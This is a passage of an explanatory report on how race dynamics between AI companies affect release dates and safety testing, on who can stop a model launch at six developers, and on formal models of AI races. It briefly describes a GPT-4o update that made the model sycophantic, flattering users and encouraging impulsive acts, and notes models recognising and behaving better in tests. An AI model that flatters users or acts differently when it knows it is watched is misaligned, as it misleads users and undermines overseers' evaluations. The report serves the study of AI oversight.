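# How competition between AI developers affects release dates and safety testing, and what independent oversight changes

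## How a model gets released, and where competition enters

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models). They sell access through chat applications and through interfaces that other firms use to build software. A company usually replaces its best model after some months. Before the new model's release, the developer, and sometimes outside groups, carry out safety testing, which checks the model for dangerous capabilities such as skill at breaking into computers, for vulnerability to misuse, and for unwanted behaviour of its own.

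Testing takes time, and whoever sets a launch date has to weigh what another week of tests might find against what a competitor might announce in that week. Release pressure is the push to launch a model or feature sooner, or with less preparation, because of what rivals have done or seem about to do. Writers on AI risk often take its effect on testing for granted. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race dynamics among the conditions that make every other risk worse, arguing that these dynamics "create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing". Checking this causal claim about how companies behave requires some knowledge of what happens between the end of training and a launch.

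### From a trained model to a launch

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then shape how it behaves in a phase called post-training. OpenAI described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers tune the base model on good answers written by people or other models. They then have the model write its own answers, score those for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Along the way they save intermediate versions, known as snapshots or checkpoints. The version the company means to ship is called the release candidate.

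Internal tests come next, or run at the same time. OpenAI's list of tests in 2025 began with automated question sets on mathematics, coding and conversation, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff used the model. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, were mostly about whether a malicious user could cause harm with the model. Potential frontier models were also tested for whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and went through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its faults. The last item was a trial with a small number of real users.

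The least harmful way to save time is to test checkpoints while the model is still training, which doesn't weaken the tests if the developer also tests the final version. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it tested several snapshots, including some without safety training, as well as the final release candidate, and counted the highest score any snapshot reached. If nobody repeats the tests on the final version, the results describe a model the public will never use. In its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI cautioned that the production model's exact figures might "vary slightly" from the published ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thought the gap was much wider. He quoted an OpenAI employee who said the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. The employee blamed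 the pace of progress, which required the company to write so many of these reports. If the released model is more capable than the tested one, the tests understate the danger. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's position in 2025 was that its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

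Rushing can also affect the quality of the tests a developer does run. Anthropic says its staff used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that was evaluating the model. The company judged the risk small for this model, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Any outside testers work within a testing window, the time between getting a near-final model and its release. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that testers with three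 weeks or less can run their existing tools and catch obvious faults, but usually cannot design new tests, build the surrounding software that brings out a model's full ability, or repeat failed runs. The likely result is a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous capability. A long window delays release, and the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days until the tested version differs too much from the released one. A company that wants both a long window and a test of the version it releases has to stop changing the model early.

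The amount of outside testing varies by company. *Indicator Survey Responses* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) contains developers' own answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI replied that outside groups had received early checkpoints and launch candidates of its o3 model, and that the longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks. Testers of the same model had told the Financial Times that they had days, rather than weeks. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported that its longest continuous access lasted more than three weeks, and xAI replied that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

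Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. These may include training the model to refuse certain requests, separate programs that scan its inputs and outputs, or monitors that can stop a task midway. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, needed extensive safeguards because it was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyberattack skill under its safety policy. A safety policy is a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's test set to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. A company can release a model before it has finished tuning the safeguards by making them too strict, and OpenAI expected Astra's to interfere with some legitimate work at first. This inconveniences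 users, but it is better than releasing a model with safeguards that are too loose.

The developer then describes its tests, the model's risks and the safeguards in a system card, which some companies call a model card. This documentation can also be late or need correcting. Anthropic promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 shortly after the launch, and added the link on 10 February 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, clarified the alignment section six days later and, on 22 September, corrected the scores on a health benchmark that it had run with a faulty configuration. A company that publishes a report late may still have made an informed decision to release the model, since Anthropic had already prepared its report. But outsiders lose the chance to object before the model is in use.

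At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. For o3 and o4-mini, two 2025 models, it determined that neither reached the "High" danger threshold in any category the company tracks, according to their system card. At Anthropic, specialist teams write a capabilities report, a separate internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine which safeguards the model requires. Independent oversight requires people who do not depend on the chief executive and who have the information and authority to delay or stop a release. Internal reviewers do not meet this definition because they are not independent, and outside testers generally do not meet it because they lack the authority. Outside testers sometimes lack control even over their own findings, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what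 goes into its system cards. Whether anyone at a given company meets the definition depends mostly on who owns and controls the company.

In a staged release, the company gives a model to a limited group, or holds some capabilities back, before general release. OpenAI restricted Astra even among its own staff at the start. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that on 3 September the company opened the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and to developers "in the coming days", while keeping the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Staging lets a company claim a launch date while part of the safety work continues. How much it improves safety depends on how long the restrictions last. A few days is enough to notice a glaring fault but hardly enough to study a subtle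 one, while restrictions on specific capabilities continue to give protection until they are lifted or fail.

### New models and new features

Companies also release updates to existing models and new features for them, such as image editing, voice, companion characters or agents that carry out tasks unattended. These often get a lighter review because most of the heavy tests measure what a model is capable of, and a feature built on a tested model may add nothing that those tests would detect. But a feature changes who uses the model, what they use it for, and what the model can access. Lighter review was not automatic at OpenAI, whose 2025 list required red teaming for models that introduced "risky new product surfaces". When the company introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, it covered them in an appendix added to the Astra card on 29 September 2026.

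An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, shows how the lighter path can fail. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback on 28 April. The update had made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Before the launch, automated tests had given good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The review process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch because trial users had liked the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that it should not regard any launch as small.

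Nobody at OpenAI named a rival as the reason for that launch, so the episode is evidence about light review and not about competition. The two could easily occur together, though, because a feature is usually quicker to build and copy than a model, and release pressure is probably strongest where a company can respond to a rival within weeks. A frontier model also normally comes with a dated system card, while a feature may come with only a blog post, so any study that relies on published safety reports will cover model launches better than feature launches.

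### Four audiences

Outsiders cannot directly measure the quality of a company's research, so they rely on signals. A signal is a visible act or result, such as a launch, a benchmark score or a delay, from which outsiders infer something they cannot observe about the company.

Customers favor a model that does their work better or more cheaply, and large businesses also want one that will not embarrass them. Investors want growth and some assurance that the company will still be near the front in two years. Researchers deciding where to work look for the strongest models and the most computing power, though some care a great deal about how carefully an employer tests. Rivals may bring forward their own launches in response to a release, and a delay gives them more time. Only rivals respond to the release date itself. The other three groups respond to how the developer compares with its competitors,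 which depends on the date because a model that would have led the field in March may look ordinary in May.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for business readers, said OpenAI's launches had "fallen off the breakneck pace" of its rivals. This was partly deliberate, because OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the staged launch to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model and presented OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. When a company delays a model for safety, then, some of its audience may hold the delay against it. Delay can also earn trust if people believe the stated reason, and whether they believe it depends on how much the company gives up by waiting.

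### The case for releasing early

There is a serious argument that faster release makes AI safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly, in a single event, and so at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in real use, and each release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's experience offers some support. In 2022, after two years of selling access to GPT-3, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. In 2026 it gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI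 paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored access.

Companies could learn some of what they now learn from deployment by testing before release. The sycophantic update is an example. A former OpenAI tester argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI had not run the right tests and should have had tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's own account confirms that those tests were missing.

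The kind of deployment that developers learn from also matters. The long-running model's faults appeared while a small group of employees used it under close watch, with access that the company could withdraw. That supports early, limited release, but gives much less support to a general release a few weeks sooner because a competitor has launched. The argument also depends on mistakes being recoverable. OpenAI could roll back a flattering chatbot in about a day, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once someone has them.

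A shorter testing window also need not mean a weaker test if software can do in hours what used to take people weeks. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such method. Engineers take recent conversations with an older model, delete its last answer, have the candidate model write a new one, and count how often unwanted behaviour appears. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations and, for one model, registered its predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance. Across the models it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold. The method also gets round the growing problem that models recognise tests and may behave better in them. One model took simulated conversations for tests 5.1% of the time and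 real ones 5.4% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for conventional test sets.

The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI presents it as a complement to red teaming and to targeted tests for rare, severe harm. It is weakest for new kinds of feature, because old conversations are a poor guide to how people will use them. Automation can therefore shorten the search for common faults without much loss, but the search for rare and dangerous ones still takes skilled people days.

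### Three causal questions

Behind the general worry about racing are three separate questions.

1. Does a rival's launch bring a release forward?
2. Does an earlier release mean less safety testing?
3. Does independent oversight change either of these?

It is hard to show that competition brought a release forward, because nobody can observe when the company would have launched without pressure from its rival. Launches that fall close together suggest a connection, but the timing may also coincide because companies buy similar chips at similar times, adopt the same techniques and aim for the same conferences. The best evidence would be an internal plan whose release date changed after the rival's launch, or testimony from someone who was present when the date was moved. Formal models and experiments can show that competition is able to speed up releases under stated conditions, but not that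 it did so on a particular occasion.

Judging how competition affects safety testing requires knowing what testers did. Calendar time is a crude measure of that, because a company could launch early and test just as well if automation made up for the lost time, or launch late and test badly. Useful evidence would include the length of the testing window, the version tested, the tests that staff planned and then dropped, and the date of the safety report. System cards supply some of this in the companies' own words. Staff and outside testers can supply more, though those who speak to reporters may not be typical.

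The third calls for comparing companies with and without independent oversight when they face the same rival launch. There are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in wealth, in their founders' views and in how far behind they are, so a difference in conduct between two of them could have several causes. A change of governance within one company would be more informative, as would a documented case in which a board or outside body had the power to hold back a release and used it. If a board has never stopped a release, it may be powerless, or managers may delay weak candidates themselves because they know the board would object.

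## Who can stop a release at each company

When a chief executive wants to answer a rival's launch with a model that others think is not ready, someone with authority over releases or the power to dismiss the chief executive can intervene. The threat of dismissal can be enough. Neither power helps overseers who learn about a model only after it is public, so what they see and when also matters. Charters, stock-market filings and official statements show much of this for six developers, but companies seldom disclose whether anyone has used either power.

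| Company | Who can delay a launch | Who can remove the chief executive | What overseers see before release | Use of the power so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk; the board could order a delay, but he elects its members | Only holders of Class B shares, and Musk has 91.6% of them | What management brings to the board; the one committee that must be fully independent deals with the accounts | No publicly known case |
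| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg; the board in principle | The board in principle, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors | What management brings to the board | No publicly known case of directors stopping a model |
| Alphabet (Google) | Management, with advice from internal safety councils; the board in principle | The board, which the two founders can elect if they vote together | Internal councils review models; directors see what management brings them | No publicly known case of directors stopping a model |
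| OpenAI | Management; the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The committee receives briefings on safety tests of major models | Directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and he was back within days; the committee's chair would not say in 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The board, most of which a trust has the right to elect | The 2024 safety policy sent test reports to the board and the trust before deployment | The trust has appointed directors; no publicly known stop |
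| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng; Chinese regulators, for public services in China | Nobody without Liang's consent, since he controls the company | Regulators receive a security assessment of public services | No publicly known case |

### How SpaceX's shares work

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's directors are now responsible for Grok. SpaceX listed on the stock market four months later. The US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 11 June, according to SpaceX (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, sets out the terms of the listing.

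A company with dual-class shares issues two kinds of share with different numbers of votes. SpaceX sold Class A shares, which have one vote each, to the public. Class B shares have ten votes each, and the company can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain entities that the charter permits. According to the filing, there would be about 7.38 billion Class A and 5.70 billion Class B shares after the offering, with Class B carrying 57 billion of the 64.3 billion votes. Musk's 0.85 billion Class A and 5.22 billion Class B shares make up 46% of all shares but carry 82.4% of the votes. If every share had one vote, he would still be by far the largest shareholder, but the others together could outvote him.

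The filing lists his voting power as 82.3% if the banks running the sale buy all the extra shares they have an option on, and as 84.4% in a count that includes shares he could soon buy with options. His total includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain performance conditions.

These votes let Musk decide who sits on the board. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk's 82% of the vote decides those seats too. Class B holders keep the right to elect a majority as long as any Class B share exists. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so holders who keep theirs own a growing percentage of the class as others sell.

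Control of the board in turn brings an exemption. Under the rules of the Nasdaq exchange, a company is "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the voting power in elections of directors. (Fortune (2026) attributes the status to Musk's owning over half the shares, but the test counts votes.) A controlled company need not have:

- a majority of independent directors,
- a fully independent committee to nominate directors,
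- a fully independent committee to set executives' pay, or
- yearly reviews of how those two committees perform.

SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions and did not expect its committee on pay and nominations to be fully independent. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reported that the company must still have an independent audit committee. Audit committees oversee accounts and financial controls, and the exchange's rules don't require them to examine whether an AI model is ready to release.

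SpaceX's charter goes further than the exemptions by allowing only a majority vote of the Class B shares to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk owns 91.6% of that class. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, quote Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, who called the provision uncommon. He said that boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

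If seven of the eight directors thought a new Grok model was too dangerous to launch, they could instruct Musk to wait, because the removal clause doesn't limit the board's ordinary authority over the business. But they could not dismiss him, and he could then vote out all seven, with or without cause. However conscientious these directors may be, they don't meet this report's definition of independent oversight, because their seats depend on the chief executive.

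Several also have other ties to Musk. Gwynne Shotwell is SpaceX's president. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Antonio Gracias and Steve Jurvetson are former Tesla directors, and Gracias joined the boards of two more Musk companies in May 2026. Donald Harrison, by contrast, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. His career does not depend on Musk, but any objection he raised to a Grok launch could look like help for his employer.

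### The investors' objections

Three large public pension investors wrote to SpaceX in May, relying on press reports because the filing was not yet public (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). They represented funds of New York City, New York State and California with more than $1 trillion combined. Such funds hold much of their money in portfolios that copy a stock index. Once SpaceX joins the main indices, they will own it whether or not they like its governance, and they largely won't be able to sell in protest, as dissatisfied investors usually do.

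They asked for equal votes, or an end to the extra votes within seven years. They also wanted a majority of independent directors, a chair who is not the chief executive, and no rule that an officer can be removed only with that officer's consent. The remaining requests concerned lawsuits and SpaceX's dealings with Musk's other companies.

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, issued *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) on 9 June. It raised most of the same points, and its voting figure for Musk, 88.4%, is higher than any in the filing. The Council wanted at least two-thirds of the directors to be independent and, if Musk remained chairman, a lead independent director with the right to approve what information goes to the board. This right may be the most useful item on either list for AI releases,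 because directors need to know about a launch before they can object to it.

Both letters also attacked the limits on shareholders' legal action. Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue directors on the company's behalf. To put a proposal to a shareholder meeting, sponsors must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% of the votes combined, so sponsors cannot reach 67% without soliciting him. The bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials, and require disputes to go to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration.

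SpaceX argues in its filing that Musk's large stake gives him a reason to help the company succeed, and describes his leadership as critical to its technology. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* presents the arrangement as a way to avoid the frustrations he has had at Tesla, which has a single class of shares. Tesla shareholders have often sued, and activists have called for his dismissal.

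Legal scholars were debating founder control well before the AI boom. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended it in the Yale Law Journal in 2016, arguing that a founder may see value in a plan that outside investors cannot yet recognise, and that secure control prevents those investors from ending the plan early. Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel replied in the Virginia Law Review in 2017 that a founder's advantage tends to fade over time even though the founder keeps control, and they also recommended time limits.

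Their dispute is about a company's value and only partly applies to safety. A founder with secure control can hold a model back despite shareholders who are impatient for revenue, or rush it out over anyone's objections. None of the pension funds' six requests mentions AI models, and a board that answered to investors might well press for earlier launches. Equal voting rights would make Musk easier to overrule, but whether that delayed Grok releases would depend on what the people overruling him wanted.

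### Independent directors at Meta and Alphabet

Meta is a controlled company too, because Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes. Yet it has kept a majority of independent directors, as Dastin and colleagues point out. Under the exchange's definition, directors can count as independent even if Zuckerberg can vote them out, as long as they don't have ties to the company such as a job there, substantial payments or a close relative in management.

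When Meta listed in 2012, as Facebook, it gave extra votes to several early shareholders. Wang and Binnie explain that control became more concentrated as early investors sold their shares. Meta's directors still have the formal authority to dismiss Zuckerberg, while SpaceX's directors lack the equivalent authority under its charter. But Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so an attempt to remove him would work only if he chose not to fight it. Independent directors can still ask awkward questions, insist on seeing test results or resign publicly. A founder who cares about his reputation may give way, but if he does not, the directors can do nothing more.

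A board can meet its stock exchange's standard for independence and still fail a stricter one. Most of Tesla's directors count as independent under Nasdaq's standards, but in 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay award after finding that the board which granted it had lacked independence from him. The state's supreme court restored the pay in December 2025. Levine and colleagues note that it did so because cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy, and that it did not rule on the finding about the board.

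In 2025, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not have a controlling stake in the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly over half the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. The board can therefore dismiss Pichai in practice, provided the founders do not object, which makes him easier to replace than Zuckerberg or Musk. However, final authority rests with two large shareholders rather than with anyone whose job is safety.

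Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has internal councils that review models before release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, through a legal structure that would have kept powerful AI out of a single company's control, and that Google had turned them down.

### What OpenAI's directors knew, and what they did

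In 2022, OpenAI's governance was almost the opposite of SpaceX's. A non-profit board governed the business and could dismiss Altman by a simple majority. He held no controlling shares, and investors had no vote in choosing directors. If formal power were enough, this board could have delayed any launch.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the board then, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had received no advance notice and had learned of the launch on Twitter. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Keach Hagey reported one such dispute in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Altman had told directors that a safety panel shared with Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that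 the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director heard about it from an employee.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many of them stood to make money from a pending share sale that his departure had put in doubt. Within five days the company agreed to take him back. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four who had voted against him, lost their board seats.

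OpenAI gave a different account. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events and published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. According to the summary, Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, and did not foresee how popular it would be.

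Both accounts of the ChatGPT launch could be true. Managers may have thought a research preview too minor to take to the board, much as OpenAI later regarded its sycophantic update as a small change. But if managers tell the board only about launches they consider important, the board can control only those. Toner's complaint is that the board was not informed, and more formal authority would not have fixed that.

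If WilmerHale's conclusion is right, the dismissal was not an attempt to stop a product, so it cannot show what would happen to a board that tried to stop one. It does show that directors can lose even when their legal power is undisputed and their opponents have none. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, treats this as a general weakness of companies with a social mission, since investors and staff with money at stake can pull such a company back towards profit. The problem may instead have been how the directors handled the dismissal. They gave staff no reason that anyone could check, and a board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept more of the staff on its side.

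### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, but its control comes mainly from its special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors.

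The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI gave this committee briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and the authority to delay launches. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit, secured firmer terms when they agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. Under these terms, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business but may attend its board meetings.

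Formally, this is closer to independent oversight than anything at the other five companies, but most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business when the new structure began. When the committee decides whether to stop a launch, any members who serve on both boards are also responsible for making that launch a success. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

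The Foundation could keep control after a stock listing because its control rests on special rights to appoint directors, not on the size of its stake. Public shareholders would be unable to choose the directors, much as at SpaceX, though control would lie with a non-profit instead of the chief executive. The points to check in any prospectus are whether the appointment rights survive unchanged and whether the committee keeps its power to halt a release.

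### Anthropic's trust and DeepSeek's owner

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares whose only purpose is to elect directors. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the number of directors the trustees could elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years. The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

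The trustees therefore have indirect power over releases. They cannot forbid one, but they can choose directors who might, and a board majority could replace the chief executive. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to send that decision and the reports behind it to the board and the trust before going ahead. The policy gave the trust no veto, but it promised the trust much more information than OpenAI's directors had in 2022.

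The trust's other weakness is that a large enough majority of stockholders can change its terms without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic included this provision in case the experiment went wrong, and the required majority was to rise over time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to list its shares. A listing would change who the stockholders are, perhaps from a few investors who accepted the trust when they bought in to many who never thought about it. Spreading the votes more widely could make the provision harder to use, but the new stockholders could also have less patience with the trust.

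DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has by far the simplest structure. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, financed it through his hedge fund, and reporters who examined Chinese corporate records in 2025 put his stake at about 84%. Because the company is private, no stock exchange rule requires it to have independent directors. The outside check is the state, which since August 2023 has required providers of many public AI services in China to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can use these requirements to delay a launch, but the assessment mostly covers prohibited content. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so any stop has to come before publication.

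### A named person and a tested stop

A charter can show who has a power but not whether that power would work, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public test. A company should name the person who owns the decision to release, not just a committee or job title, so that someone can explain the decision afterwards. It should also say when the arrangement took effect and publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it should show that somebody has used the power to stop a release, or tested it under independent observation, and disclose if nobody has.

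The paper gives more weight to changed decisions than to the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean either alert overseers or careless work earlier on. It cites Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and used many of them, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The authors find that no laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop a release or any other action. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. This settles what overseers can see, but the authors think it leaves out independent funding and the authority to halt. They propose that a pooled fund pay a supervisor inside each laboratory, so that no company pays its own critics. The supervisor could block a short published list of actions, including the release of a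 model above a stated level of capability. To check whether the supervisor is independent in practice, they would ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

Their claim about outsiders is a little too strong if the OpenAI Foundation counts as outside OpenAI. The Foundation's committee has a named chair, a date and a written power to halt releases, but it lacks a published number and a stop that anyone can confirm. SpaceX could name someone at once, but that person would be Musk, who would answer to himself. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in 2023 when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was reinstated in less than a week.

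*Who Can Say No?* supports its proposal with comparisons to banking, aviation and other fields, but concedes that no theory it cites establishes that the measures would work. The requirement for a tested stop also has a loophole, because a company could pass by holding a drill on a minor update with observers present. That would prove that the procedure exists and that staff follow it in a drill, but not that they would follow it when a model is finished, a rival launched the day before, and the chief executive wants to ship.

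## Formal models of racing between developers

In a formal model of a race, the modeller defines mathematically what each developer can choose, what it gains by winning and what everyone loses in a disaster. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Real people may behave differently from the developers in the model, who know the rules and calculate perfectly.

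### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
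- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, while at µ = 2 the capability gap between two teams can be up to two points.

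Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all n teams have the same safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. It would have won one race in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

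In this model, adding teams increases the danger, because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. Greater enmity between teams also increases the danger, because it raises the gain from beating a rival.

If teams know their own capabilities but not their rivals', weak teams cut the most precautions. The strongest team still wins, so the risk comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak.

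If every team knows every team's capability, the leader bases its safety level, s, on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below s. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The second team gives up once s falls to Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

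The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In some cases, the risk is lower when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak team seldom beats four others.

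The model's main weakness as a picture of today's companies is that it covers a single race, in which each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. AI companies release new systems every few months, and one that launches second still sells its system, so its precautions matter too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the model to include the loser's precautions, with states as the competitors. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct affects safety more, relative to the winner's.

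### When two firms could slow down together

Companies that compete for years can watch each other and adjust their pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur, at a rate per unit of time called the hazard. Since g is less than 1, two firms that race will outrun the threshold, while two firms that pace move along it at speed g.

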